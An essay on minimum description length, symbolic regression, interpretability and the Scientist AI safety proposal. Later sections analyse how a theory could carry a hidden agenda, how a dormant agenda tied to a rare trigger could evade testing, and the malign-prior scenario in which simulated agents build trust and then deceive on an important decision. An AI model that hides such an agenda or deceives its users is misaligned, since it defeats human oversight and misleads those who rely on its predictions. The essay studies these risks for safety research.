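Symbolic regression is the search for a formula that fits data. *NestyNet. III. Symbolic Regression from Analytic Neural Surrogates* (2026) states the usual goal, which is to find the formula $f$ that minimises

$$\sum_i \| y_i - f(x_i) \|^2 + \lambda\, C(f)$$

The sum is the squared error, and $C(f)$ is the complexity of the formula, often measured as the number of nodes, where each number, variable and operation is a node. This resembles a two-part code, except that the researcher chooses the penalty $\lambda$ for each node. The search is hard because there are so many formulas. The longest one in a well-known set of physics problems has 40 nodes, and even if you know where each operation goes, there are about $1.4 \times 10^{32}$ ways to fill in the nodes.

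For example, engineers can calculate how strongly a material resists shearing, $\mu$, from its resistance to stretching, $Y$, and a number $\sigma$ that describes how much it narrows when stretched:

$$\mu = \frac{Y}{2(1+\sigma)}$$

This has seven nodes: three operations, two variables and two numbers. For many metals, $\sigma$ is close to 0.3, so $\mu = 0.385Y$ is a good approximation with only three nodes.

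Suppose a system has 100 exact measurements, with $Y$ spread evenly from 1 to 3 in some unit and $\sigma$ from 0.25 to 0.35. The short formula is never wrong by more than about 4%, and its total squared error is about 0.03. The full formula has no error but four extra nodes, so the system chooses it only if the penalty per node is less than about 0.008, and otherwise chooses the short one. An engineer who works only with these metals might find the short formula accurate enough, and could use it without knowing what $\sigma$ is. But for rubber, with $\sigma$ near 0.5, the short formula gives an answer about 15% too high, and nothing in it would show the reader this.

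*Fast Symbolic Regression Benchmarking* (2025) uses the same physics problem to illustrate that a formula can have infinitely many equivalents of similar complexity. For instance, $Y/(\sigma + \sigma + 2)$ has seven nodes, as the full formula does, but an engineer would probably take longer to recognise it.

### How benchmarks measure interpretability

Recent work on symbolic regression often treats a formula's size as a measure of interpretability. *Iterated Agent for Symbolic Regression* (2025) describes the number of nodes as a proxy for interpretability, and *Complex Equation Learner* (2026) also reports the number of nodes "to assess interpretability". *GENSR* (2026) counts the tokens in a formula and describes formulas with fewer tokens as more human-readable. All three papers define these measures by the formula alone, without reference to a reader.

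The benchmarks do measure other things carefully. *GESR* (2026) averages over 20 runs and compares formula size only on problems that every method fits almost perfectly, so no method can look good by giving short but inaccurate answers. *Complex Equation Learner* also tests formulas outside the range of the training data, where $0.385Y$ would fail.

*SymbolicArena* (2026) has separate scores for finding the right formula and for keeping it short. A formula equivalent to the right one gets 1 for recovery. Any other valid formula gets

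$$0.5\,(S_{\text{tree}}\, F_v\, F_o)^{1/3}$$

where the three factors measure how well its structure, variables and operations match, each on a scale from 0 to 1. The approximation $0.385Y$ has one of the two variables and one of the three operations, which gives $F_v = 2/3$ and $F_o = 1/2$. It would therefore get at most 0.35 for recovery, even though it would do very well on size. This distinguishes a short formula from a correct one, but neither score measures whether a person can use it.

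*FrontierCS* (2025) includes a task that scores formulas on both accuracy and simplicity. Its measure of complexity adds 2 for each operation that takes two inputs, such as addition, and 1 for each that takes one, such as a sine or an exponential. For one dataset, a human expert using symbolic regression tools found a formula with complexity 12, and the language model GPT 5 found one with complexity 19. The expert's formula may well be easier to understand, but its lower complexity score doesn't establish that, because the measure also gives $x + x$ and $e^{e^x}$ the same complexity of 2.

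Size probably predicts comprehensibility to some degree. In Slack and colleagues' experiment, people took longer when a model required more operations, and with decision trees they also made more mistakes. A benchmark could measure how well size predicts comprehensibility by giving people formulas with the same number of nodes and asking them to predict the output or explain what happens when one variable doubles.

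### Theories in symbols that nobody chose

Symbolic regression uses symbols people know, but NEO, the system Baek, Lee and colleagues (2026) built in *Learning to Theorize the World from Observation*, creates its own. NEO takes pairs of observations, one from before a change and one from after it, and must find a program that turns the first into the second. If an object moves down and changes colour, for example, the ideal program has one step for the movement and another for the colour.

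NEO chooses the length $k$ of its program by minimising $\lambda^k$ times the remaining error, with $\lambda$ greater than 1. With a $\lambda$ of 1.2, for example, an extra step would be worth adding only if it reduced the error by at least a sixth. Baek and colleagues present this as an application of MDL. They assume that the shortest programs will use the most reusable steps, which NEO can then combine in new ways.

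In the test, NEO infers a program from one pair of observations and applies it to a different starting point where the same change takes place. The error shows whether NEO has found a reusable rule or just fitted one example. This is a good test of whether the theory generalises, but no person reads the theory.

Even a short NEO program can be hard to understand, because its symbols have no predefined meaning. A neural network carries out each step, and only its weights determine what a symbol does. A program might consist of just symbol 7 followed by symbol 2, but a complete description would also have to include the network. NEO's theories are therefore only partly explicit. A person might still learn what the symbols mean by watching what each one does, because Baek and colleagues train NEO so that every intermediate step corresponds to a possible observation.

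Juliano (2019), in *Position Paper*, anticipated this difficulty for systems that write their models as source code. He called it the labelling problem and illustrated it with function names like `_EB29F654701535CC`. The problem also includes the familiar patterns and comments that readable code needs. Juliano thought legibility should take priority over efficiency and warned that relying only on data compression could be "extremely misleading". He proposed, but had not built, a system that would first write a version for people and then translate it into a faster one, with a proof that the two are equivalent. People could then read the first version and let a machine check the second.

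### Short explanations of neural networks

Other researchers start with a trained neural network and look for a description of it that people can understand. A common tool is the sparse autoencoder, which rewrites the activity inside a network as a combination of a few features from a large dictionary. Suppose it uses 50 of 16,384 features for a given input. Naming each feature takes 14 bits, and if recording its strength takes another 8, describing all 50 takes 1,100 bits.

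Using fewer features doesn't always make an explanation simpler. If a dictionary had a separate feature for each of a billion inputs, one feature would be enough to explain any input, and naming it would take only about 30 bits. But the dictionary would be a list of a billion individual cases. A two-part code avoids this by also counting the bits needed to describe the dictionary.

*From Mechanistic to Compositional Interpretability* (Gauderis, Dooms and colleagues, 2026) cites two projects that use description length. Ayonrinde, Pearce and Sharkey (2024) used minimum description length (MDL) to assess the explanations that sparse autoencoders give. Braun, Bushnaq and colleagues (2025) used description length to split a network's weights into simple components, only a few of which matter for any one input.

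Gauderis and colleagues try to explain when this kind of compression helps people. They divide the complexity of an explanation into two parts. One is the length of a description of the network's components and connections, which a computer can work to reduce. The other is the difficulty of relating those components to concepts the reader has. They acknowledge that this difficulty is subjective and depends on the reader's goals, prior beliefs and ability to compute.

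Suppose a new way of dividing up a network shortens the description of the network from 1,000,000 bits to 600,000, but the new components are so unfamiliar that explaining them takes 700,000 bits instead of 200,000. The total rises from 1.2 million bits to 1.3 million, so the explanation is worse. Gauderis and colleagues require the reduction in the first number to be at least as large as any increase in the second.

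Gauderis and colleagues also prove that compression always meets this criterion if shorter descriptions go to networks whose components are easier to interpret. The proof is sound, but to design such a code, someone would already have to know what people find easy to interpret. They suggest building in features such as sparsity and hierarchy, which they expect to help. They cite evidence that compression often produces interpretable results in practice, and say that researchers have explored the second cost much less than the first. They note that their measure of complexity assumes unlimited computing power, which makes it a poor model of a person, who can't work out perfect play in Go from the rules alone.

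### Teaching a person as the test

King (2026), in *The Past and Future of AI Scientists*, reviews systems that form hypotheses, test them and revise their beliefs. He calls for rigorous evaluation of these systems and cites the goal of automating Nobel-quality discoveries by 2050. A system might reach that goal with theories that nobody understands. Researchers could measure comprehension directly by having the system teach its discoveries to human scientists. Unlike scoring by length, this wouldn't penalise a system for adding examples, familiar names or a second explanation.

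Muggleton and colleagues ran a small version of such a test in chemistry, and students did much better after reading the rules a program had learned. A test for scientific discoveries should also include cases where the theory is wrong, because an AI system that teaches well could persuade people of a false theory.

King's review includes machine-learned rules for predicting part of a protein's structure, which he and Michael Sternberg published in 1990 and which he describes as comprehensible. It also includes AlphaFold 2, a neural network that predicts whole structures far more accurately than earlier methods, but without using an explicit theory that people could learn from it.

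Teaching is too slow to use on a million candidates, but researchers could use it on the ten or twenty that a search ranks highest. If they included a few longer candidates that fit the data equally well, they could also test whether the shorter ones were easier to learn.

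## What a safety argument built on explicit theories needs

Bengio and co-authors want their Scientist AI to estimate how likely an action is to cause harm, so that people can block actions that look too dangerous. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* gives several reasons to trust these estimates, and most of them rely partly on the preference for short theories.

### The Scientist AI argument

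The system consists of two neural networks, a world model and an inference machine. The world model generates theories, each of which describes a piece of a causal model by giving some statements about the world and the direct causal links between them. A theory's weight is its length-based prior multiplied by the probability it gives to the data. The inference machine answers questions and is trained partly on synthetic data that the world model generates.

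The system's answers average over the plausible theories. Suppose two theories fit the data equally well, and one predicts that a new drug harms 10% of patients while the other predicts that it harms none. If the theories have equal weight, the system puts the risk of harm at 5%. A system that arbitrarily settled on one theory might put it at zero.

Bengio and co-authors also expect people to be able to understand the theories. Scientists explain data with concise causal mechanisms, written in mathematics or ordinary language, and a system that favours compact theories should tend to do the same. Bengio and co-authors don't expect the inference machine to be as easy to understand. A physicist can know how particles move in flowing water and still rely in daily life on quick intuitions that are hard to put into words. Many of the inference machine's answers would be like those intuitions,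 although users could ask it for increasingly detailed explanations.

Later accounts emphasize honesty and ordinary language. In July 2026, LawZero, a nonprofit that works on safe AI, published *An AI that Predicts but has no Hidden Agenda*, which announced a paper by a team under Bengio. The paper gives a mathematical framework for a system that makes honest predictions without goals of its own. LawZero's *The Case for Scientist AI* describes the predictor as a network of theories that people can query by entering a statement in natural language. Bengio told 80,000 Hours that the same mathematics could also produce an agent with similar guarantees.

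The argument asks the theories to do several jobs, which need different properties:

| Job | What it needs |
|---|---|
| Predict accurately | A length-based prior, with enough data and computing power to correct it |
| Contain no hidden agenda | Short length and low running cost help, but so do safeguards in training and use |
| Let people inspect an answer | Comprehensibility of the parts the answer depends on |
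| Prove that an action meets a safety rule | Checkability, and terms that people understand |

### A difference of 40 bits

A prior that favors short theories makes sense for prediction because long theories are more likely to fit past data by accident. That reason holds even if nobody reads the theory.

Suppose two theories give the same probability to every possible observation, but one is 40 bits longer because it uses human concepts. In a language with about 1,000 symbols, 40 bits is about four extra symbols, but the prior gives the shorter theory $2^{40}$ (about 1.1 trillion) times the weight. Since the two theories always make the same predictions, no data can change this ratio. If a system chose between them a million times a second, in proportion to their weights, it would pick the longer one about once every 13 days.

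In Boolean algebra, for example, Wolfram's single axiom and Sheffer's three laws have exactly the same consequences. In prefix notation, which puts each operation before its arguments and needs no brackets, the axiom takes 15 symbols and the three laws take 43. With five different symbols (the dot, the equals sign and three letters), each takes about 2.3 bits, so Sheffer's laws are about 65 bits longer. A length-based prior would give Wolfram's axiom about $4 \times 10^{19}$ times the weight of Sheffer's laws, although Sheffer's laws are much easier to read.

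This doesn't make predictions worse, because the theories agree. It matters only when someone has to read the top-ranked theory.

Using human concepts doesn't always make a theory longer. If a theory uses a concept many times, defining it can save at least as many bits as the definition takes, as with "parent" in the great-grandparent program. A language with the right human concepts built in could also remove the 40-bit penalty or reverse it. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* calls the choice of language an important question but doesn't propose an answer.

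The system also can't try every theory. Bengio and co-authors compare its search to a visually impaired person looking for mountains with only an altimeter, who can never be sure of having found them all. They suggest giving the system every existing human theory to evaluate. It would then at least consider Sheffer's laws, but it would still rank Wolfram's axiom above them if its search also found that axiom.

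### What limited computing power favours

To weigh a theory, the system has to estimate how probable the theory makes the data, possibly with the inference machine. A theory that takes a lot of computation to use often gives high probability to only a few detailed outcomes. With limited computing power, the inference machine may miss those outcomes and so estimate too low a probability. Bengio and co-authors therefore expect the system to favour theories that take little computation to use.

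For example, suppose a quantum theory gives each of 100 measurements a probability of 0.9, and a chemical theory that is 60 bits longer gives each a probability of 0.8. With exact calculation, the quantum theory leads by 60 bits for length and 17 for fit. But if the inference machine can only approximate the quantum calculation crudely and gets 0.5 per measurement, the chemical theory leads by 68 bits for fit. That puts it 8 bits ahead overall, with roughly 200 times the weight.

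In the paper's example, chemistry replaces quantum physics for large molecules, and biology replaces chemistry for even larger systems. This supports comprehensibility better than shortness alone does, because people developed chemistry and biology under similar limits. It would also favor Sheffer's laws over Wolfram's axiom. Proving that $a \cdot b = b \cdot a$ from Wolfram's axiom took 104 steps, so a system with little computing power would do better with axioms that are longer but quicker to use.

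However, the running time that matters here is the computer's. Slack and colleagues suggested that people may struggle with a model that needs more than about 100 operations. At five seconds per operation, a person would need nearly 14 hours to work through a theory that takes 10,000 operations, while a processor that does a billion operations a second would need ten microseconds. Limited computing power therefore strongly favors avoiding a calculation of $10^{20}$ steps, but provides almost no incentive to cut 10,000 steps to 100. That incentive doesn't depend on whether the theory falls within Michie's human window, the range of programs that people can both understand and carry out.

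A theory can also take little compute to use and still be impossible for a person to read. The world model could write the parameters of a trained neural network into a theory. Bengio and co-authors call this a last resort, since such a theory is not compact. A network with a million 8-bit parameters adds 8 million bits to the theory. But with a billion observations, the total description is still shorter if the network saves more than 0.008 bits per observation. Given enough data, the best theory of some mechanism could therefore be a block of numbers. A reader could still see which quantities go into the block and which come out, so this would be an improvement on one large network for everything.

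More computing power would weaken the preference for theories that take little computation to use. Bengio and co-authors present it as an advantage that their system's answers approach the exact Bayesian ones as computing power grows. The exact calculation ignores how much computation a theory takes to use, so the quantum theory regains its 77-bit lead. A more powerful Scientist AI would probably be more accurate, but it would be less likely to explain things in terms of chemistry.

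### Reading the parts behind an answer

People who rely on an answer don't have to understand the whole world model. Suppose a company wants to release an enzyme that breaks down plastic in rivers, and the Scientist AI estimates a 3% chance of serious harm to fish. Reviewers would want to know which mechanisms contribute most to the 3%, what evidence there is for them, and what counts as serious harm. A theory with a million statements could be more useful to them than a 200-bit formula if they can easily find the relevant statements but would need a supercomputer to work out what the formula implies about fish.

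Averaging makes inspection harder. If the 3% comes from ten thousand theories with similar weights, a reviewer who reads ten of them has checked only about a thousandth of the total weight. A summary of how the theories differ would help more. For instance, theories in which the enzyme leaves a toxic by-product might have 15% of the weight and predict harm with a probability of 20%, while the rest predict almost none. That would account for the 3%, and the reviewers would know to measure that by-product in the river.

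Bengio and co-authors plan for the system to produce summaries that people can question in more depth. They would train it to look for short explanations that reduce the uncertainty in its answer. They would also require explanations to be coherent, and would measure coherence by the joint probability of an explanation's statements.

An explanation can meet both requirements even if the inference machine reached its answer another way. A neural network might arrive at 3% from a superficial resemblance to other enzymes and then produce a coherent explanation involving a by-product. Reviewers could test this explanation by asking the network for the probability of harm if there is no by-product. If the explanation is right, that probability should be almost zero. In small cases, they could also calculate the answer directly from the causal model and compare it with the network's.

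Asking for more detail won't always help. In the cognitive window trials, players chose worse moves after seeing an explanation that was probably too long for them to learn. Reviewers have an easier task because they can keep an explanation in front of them, but developers would still have to test whether reviewers catch mistakes in it.

### Proving that an action is safe

Some researchers want a proof instead of an estimate. Dalrymple, Bengio and colleagues set out this approach in *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (2024), which *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* cites. The approach has three parts: a world model, a specification of which outcomes are acceptable, and a verifier. The verifier produces a machine-checkable proof that the AI meets the specification if the world model is right.

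Nobody has to follow a machine-checked proof. In the five-state busy beaver proof, a sceptic who trusts Coq has to read only the 121 lines that define the terms and state the theorem, because Coq checks the other 27,000. A safety proof would divide in the same way, but people would also have to understand what every term in the specification means.

Suppose a specification for a water plant requires the chlorine in any household's water to stay below 4 milligrams per litre. The world model has a variable, v318, that is meant to represent this quantity, and the verifier proves that v318 stays below 4. If v318 stands for the average across the city, the proof is still valid, but one household could be getting twice the limit. An engineer can discover this only by reading the definition of v318 and the definitions it relies on, so those definitions have to be comprehensible even if the proof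 is not.

Readers of mathlib can misread a correct theorem in a similar way. Unlike the variables in a theorem, those in a safety specification have to correspond to things in the world. No proof can establish that correspondence, so people can only test it by comparing the world model's predictions with observations.

"Harm" is harder to define than chlorine levels. Bengio and co-authors don't expect anyone to write down a complete definition, so their guardrail considers many interpretations of a safety rule. Suppose three interpretations have weights of 60%, 30% and 10%, and an action would violate them with probabilities of 0.1%, 0.2% and 40%. The weighted average is about 4.1%, so a guardrail with a 1% threshold would block the action. A system that used only the most likely interpretation would put the probability at 0.1% and allow the action.

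This protects against careless wording, as long as the system considers a suitable interpretation. Someone still has to judge whether it does, which requires understanding the interpretations.

### Ten extra bits of hidden agenda

A theory has a hidden agenda if part of it steers the system's answers towards some goal. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* gives two reasons to expect such theories to have little weight. Adding ten bits of instructions to a theory divides its prior by $2^{10}$, or 1,024, and an elaborate agenda would need many more than ten. Planning a takeover would also take computing power away from the system's predictions, making them less accurate. Bengio and co-authors add that this threat needs further study.

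The calculation is correct for one theory with one addition, but there are 1,024 strings of ten bits. If each produced a working theory, the theories together would have as much weight as the original. The total risk therefore depends on what fraction of possible additions encode an agenda. That fraction is presumably tiny, because a random string of bits is very unlikely to describe a plan.

An agenda may take fewer bits to add when the theory already describes agents. Any good theory of human history includes people who plan and deceive. If it takes 100,000 bits to describe a planner from scratch, a theory that already has one might need only 300 more to give it a new goal and connect it to the system's answers. Those 300 bits still divide the prior by about $10^{90}$, so in an exact calculation the honest theory would easily outweigh the one with the agenda. But the real system is a neural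 network that approximates the calculation. No test could distinguish a weight of $10^{-90}$ from one of $10^{-30}$, so it would be hard to show that the network applies the penalty correctly.

Penalizing running time is a weak defence against a theory with an agenda that is dormant most of the time. Such a theory could predict accurately until some rare condition occurs, and checking for that condition might take only a few steps per question. If the condition never came up in the training data, the theory would fit that data as well as one without the agenda, and only its extra length would count against it.

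Bengio and co-authors also propose safeguards that don't depend on the prior. They would train the system on fixed data, so that it gains nothing by changing the world, and give it no memory of earlier questions. Users could ask what would happen if nobody ever saw the answer, which should prevent self-fulfilling predictions. The questions would also have to be consistent with the data. If a question assumes something impossible, the conditional probability is undefined. Any answer would then satisfy the training objective, so a hidden agenda could determine which one the system gives. A later overview by researchers at LawZero describes the general aim as separating understanding from preferences about how the world unfolds.

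None of these safeguards requires people to understand the theories. Comprehensible theories would add another check, because someone who can read the mechanisms behind an answer may notice one that should not be there.

### Agents inside short programs

The ten-bit calculation assumes that an agenda makes a theory longer. In 2016, the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano argued that agents could arise inside short programs without anyone adding them. His argument concerns the universal prior, an idealised length-based prior that gives some weight to every program. Mark Xu's *The Solomonoff Prior is Malign* points out that specifying a universe with simple laws, such as Conway's Game of Life, takes very few bits, and that agents with preferences seem likely to appear somewhere in it. Those agents might then try to influence anyone who uses the program that simulates their universe to make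 predictions.

In a comment on *Response to what does the universal prior actually look like*, Christiano describes a civilisation whose entire physics is a Turing machine with 22 states. With two symbols, such a machine takes about 285 bits to specify. Its inhabitants discover how simple their physics is and suspect that somebody is running it as part of a length-based prior. They devote a tiny share of their resources to controlling the machine's output, for instance by arranging matter in star-sized clumps or building vast numbers of cameras. They plan to give correct predictions until people rely on them, and then to give a false one when an important decision depends on it.

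Their program has to compete with an honest one that simulates our universe and outputs what a particular camera records. The honest program needs extra bits to specify where the camera is. Christiano thinks the civilisation's signals would take fewer bits to locate, because the civilisation is trying to be found, unlike whoever built the camera. If locating the camera took 300 bits and locating the signals took 250, the dishonest program would have $2^{50}$ times the weight, provided the two universes were equally simple.

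*Response to what does the universal prior actually look like* mainly objects that the inhabitants couldn't know how to affect the output. The machine writes its output on a separate tape, which nothing in their world can read. A machine with ten internal states and three tapes to read has 80 output instructions. Each might write 0, write 1 or do nothing, which makes $3^{80}$ possibilities, or about $10^{38}$. The inhabitants have no evidence to favour any of them. If their world has been useful to somebody so far, their best chance of keeping it running is to change nothing.

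Christiano replies that they don't need to know the rule. They can ignore most output rules, because nobody could control those, and influence many of the rest at once. The disagreement is about numbers of bits that nobody can calculate, so neither side can settle it.

*Am I confused about the malign universal prior argument* raises an objection that is more relevant to the Scientist AI. Nobody can compute the universal prior, so people who make real predictions have to use something else, and they will probably favour programs that answer quickly. A program that has to simulate galaxies before it answers would get very little weight. The inhabitants of those galaxies would also have trouble working out what to do, because to watch someone using their program, they would have to simulate a world that contains a simulation of their own, and that inner simulation would always lag behind the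 original.

A commenter answers that manipulation doesn't require a full simulation. For example, one of ten experts advising a government can guess which signals make the government trust an adviser without simulating it. The commenter agrees that agents couldn't outperform a predictor that made the best possible use of its computing power, but notes that the algorithms people build usually don't use theirs that well.

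A Scientist AI could not simulate billions of years of evolution to test one theory, so this route to a hidden agenda seems very unlikely. Still, the argument shows that a short theory can allow for agents. Because of irreducibility, people might not be able to tell from the rules whether agents will appear. The Scientist AI is protected from such theories because they take so much computation to run, and this protection would weaken as computing power grows.

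### The 2025 debate about legible AI

In 2025, contributors to an online forum on AI safety debated whether a very capable system could have knowledge that people can read. In *Research Agenda*, Thane Ruthenis proposes building a powerful world model without an agent to act on it. It would be written in symbols and organised from the top down so that readers could find specific information quickly. Ruthenis compares understanding it to learning a vast codebase and new physics from a textbook at the same time.

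Ruthenis argues from the way people understand complicated things in steps. They divide a body into organs, then tissues, then cells, and each step is simple for someone who has taken the previous ones. He infers that the world itself has this hierarchical structure. Its shortest complete description would record once, at a higher level, any information that several parts share. A good enough compression method should therefore find the hierarchy without anyone having to define what people find easy to read.

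To make the result readable, Ruthenis would measure length in a language people know, such as Python. If another language were better suited to describing the world, the system would first have to define it in Python, and he expects the shortest definition to be a chain of simple steps. Defining it with a neural network would take a long program, because every parameter would add to the length. He still expects some "code-golfing", which means making a program as short as possible at the expense of readability.

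Code-golfing may be a bigger problem than Ruthenis suggests. A language can take very few bits to define and still be very hard to read. Rule 110, for example, can carry out any computation and takes only eight bits to define. Ruthenis also notes that translating a program into Python adds only the fixed length of an interpreter, but the result is still unreadable if the original program was. Minimizing description length also removes boundaries between parts whenever that saves a few bits.

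One commenter pointed out that a system could keep learning about, say, wrinkles in shirts forever, so it needs goals to decide what is worth knowing. Ruthenis answered that people could make this choice by selecting the data. Another commenter argued that an accurate model of the world has to include the agents in it, and that these agents might then influence the model's output. Ruthenis suggested leaving agents out of the data, since a model of biology or physics might be enough for his purposes. The Scientist AI can't leave them out, because it has to predict how people and other AI systems would behave when it judges whether an action is harmful.

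Cole Wyeth takes a more pessimistic view in *Glass box learners want to be black box*. He thinks that someone could write a fairly short algorithm for intelligence, but that it would eventually come to look like noise as it learned and modified itself. Transformers, the networks behind language models, are already trained by fairly simple algorithms, and the results are extremely complicated. Wyeth also relies on Legg's theorem that powerful predictors must be complex, and on the fact that a maximally compressed object looks random.

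He adds that, by Blum's speedup theorem, there are some problems for which every program has a much faster alternative. A commenter explains that the faster programs skip long calculations by storing the results in a table, including some results that no general method could compute. These programs improve by storing more unexplained data rather than by using better ideas.

Another commenter asked whether the source code of a powerful AI would include a fact such as "tires are usually black." If it did, the code would contain countless such facts and be extremely complicated. If it didn't, the code would describe a learning algorithm, which could be simple, but the facts it learned could still be illegible.

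Wyeth concludes that a short algorithm isn't necessarily safe, and that safety depends on what the algorithm optimises. A commenter adds that a well-understood design can at least prevent particular failures, such as letting a tiny chance of an enormous payoff dominate every decision.

Wyeth's argument doesn't rule out what Ruthenis wants, because a learner that nobody understands can still write theories that people can read. But it counts against using compression alone to get a readable world model, since that would make the result more like noise. Ruthenis would also need a rule for keeping some redundancy where it helps readers, which a measure of length doesn't provide.

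### Remedies and their costs

One way to make the theories readable is to have the system write them in human language from the start. In *Disentangling Agency & Predictive Power Without Solving ELK*, Bengio writes that when a system learns causes, people can query it only about quantities for which it has had examples, and the hidden causes of events don't come with examples. He proposes that the system learn to express these causes in natural language. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* adds that the system should treat a claim in its training text as evidence that someone wrote it, and estimate separately whether the claim is true.

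This makes each statement readable, but a million readable statements still need organising. Words are also ambiguous, so the system might use "harmless to fish" for an enzyme that kills their eggs. Reviewers could look for such differences in meaning by asking the system what follows from a statement and comparing its answers with their own. Some useful concepts also have no name yet. The system would have to define them in existing words, and a length-based prior would penalise each definition until there was enough data to outweigh the penalty.

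Another remedy adds a comprehensibility term to the prior. If a theory $T$ takes $L(T)$ bits and a typical reader needs $C(T)$ hours to learn it well enough to pass a test, its weight could be

$$2^{-L(T) - \beta C(T)}$$

where $\beta$ is the penalty in bits for each hour. In the 40-bit example, suppose the longer theory takes 2 hours to learn and the shorter one takes 20. With $\beta = 3$, the shorter theory loses 54 bits relative to the longer one, which ends up 14 bits ahead, with about 16,000 times the weight.

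This term can do harm when the theories make different predictions. Suppose a true theory takes 500 hours to learn and a false one of equal length takes 5. The true theory starts 1,485 bits behind. If it gives each observation a probability 10% higher than the false one does, it needs about 10,800 observations to catch up, and until then the system will give the false theory more weight. Such errors are unacceptable in a guardrail. The system would also need a way to estimate $C(T)$ without testing each theory on people. If it learned from people's ratings, it might favour theories that merely sound convincing, as the longer rules did in some of Fürnkranz and colleagues' experiments.

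It would be safer to use comprehensibility only to choose between theories that make the same predictions, much as FunSearch compares program lengths only when their scores are identical. The prior would then stay the same. In the 40-bit example, the system would show people the longer theory and use either one for its calculations.

The system could also infer a theory in whatever language works best, translate it into a readable one afterwards, and have a machine check that the two versions are equivalent. This is roughly the reverse of Juliano's proposal, in which the readable version comes first. Translating afterwards avoids distorting the probabilities, and the system would have to translate only the parts that matter for a decision. A commenter on *Research Agenda* suggests that a world model needn't be symbolic if something can decode it into words. "I put the large box inside of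 the smaller box" is a valid sentence, but anyone with a sense of space knows without a symbolic proof that it's impossible. Ruthenis replies that people could keep asking the system to explain its explanations until everything is in symbols.

The equivalence check is the difficult part, because no algorithm can decide whether two arbitrary programs always give the same output. A machine can often prove equivalence for small formulas, or for programs written with such a proof in mind. Some theories may also have no exact translation that people can read. An approximate translation is still useful if the machine can prove a limit on its error, for example that the two versions never differ by more than one percentage point on a given class of questions.

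Without a proof, people would have to compare the versions on a sample of questions. If the versions give different answers to one question in 10,000, a test with 1,000 random questions has about a 90% chance of finding no difference. A 95% chance of finding at least one difference requires about 30,000 questions. A hidden agenda that depends on a rare condition would produce this kind of difference, and random questions might never include the condition.
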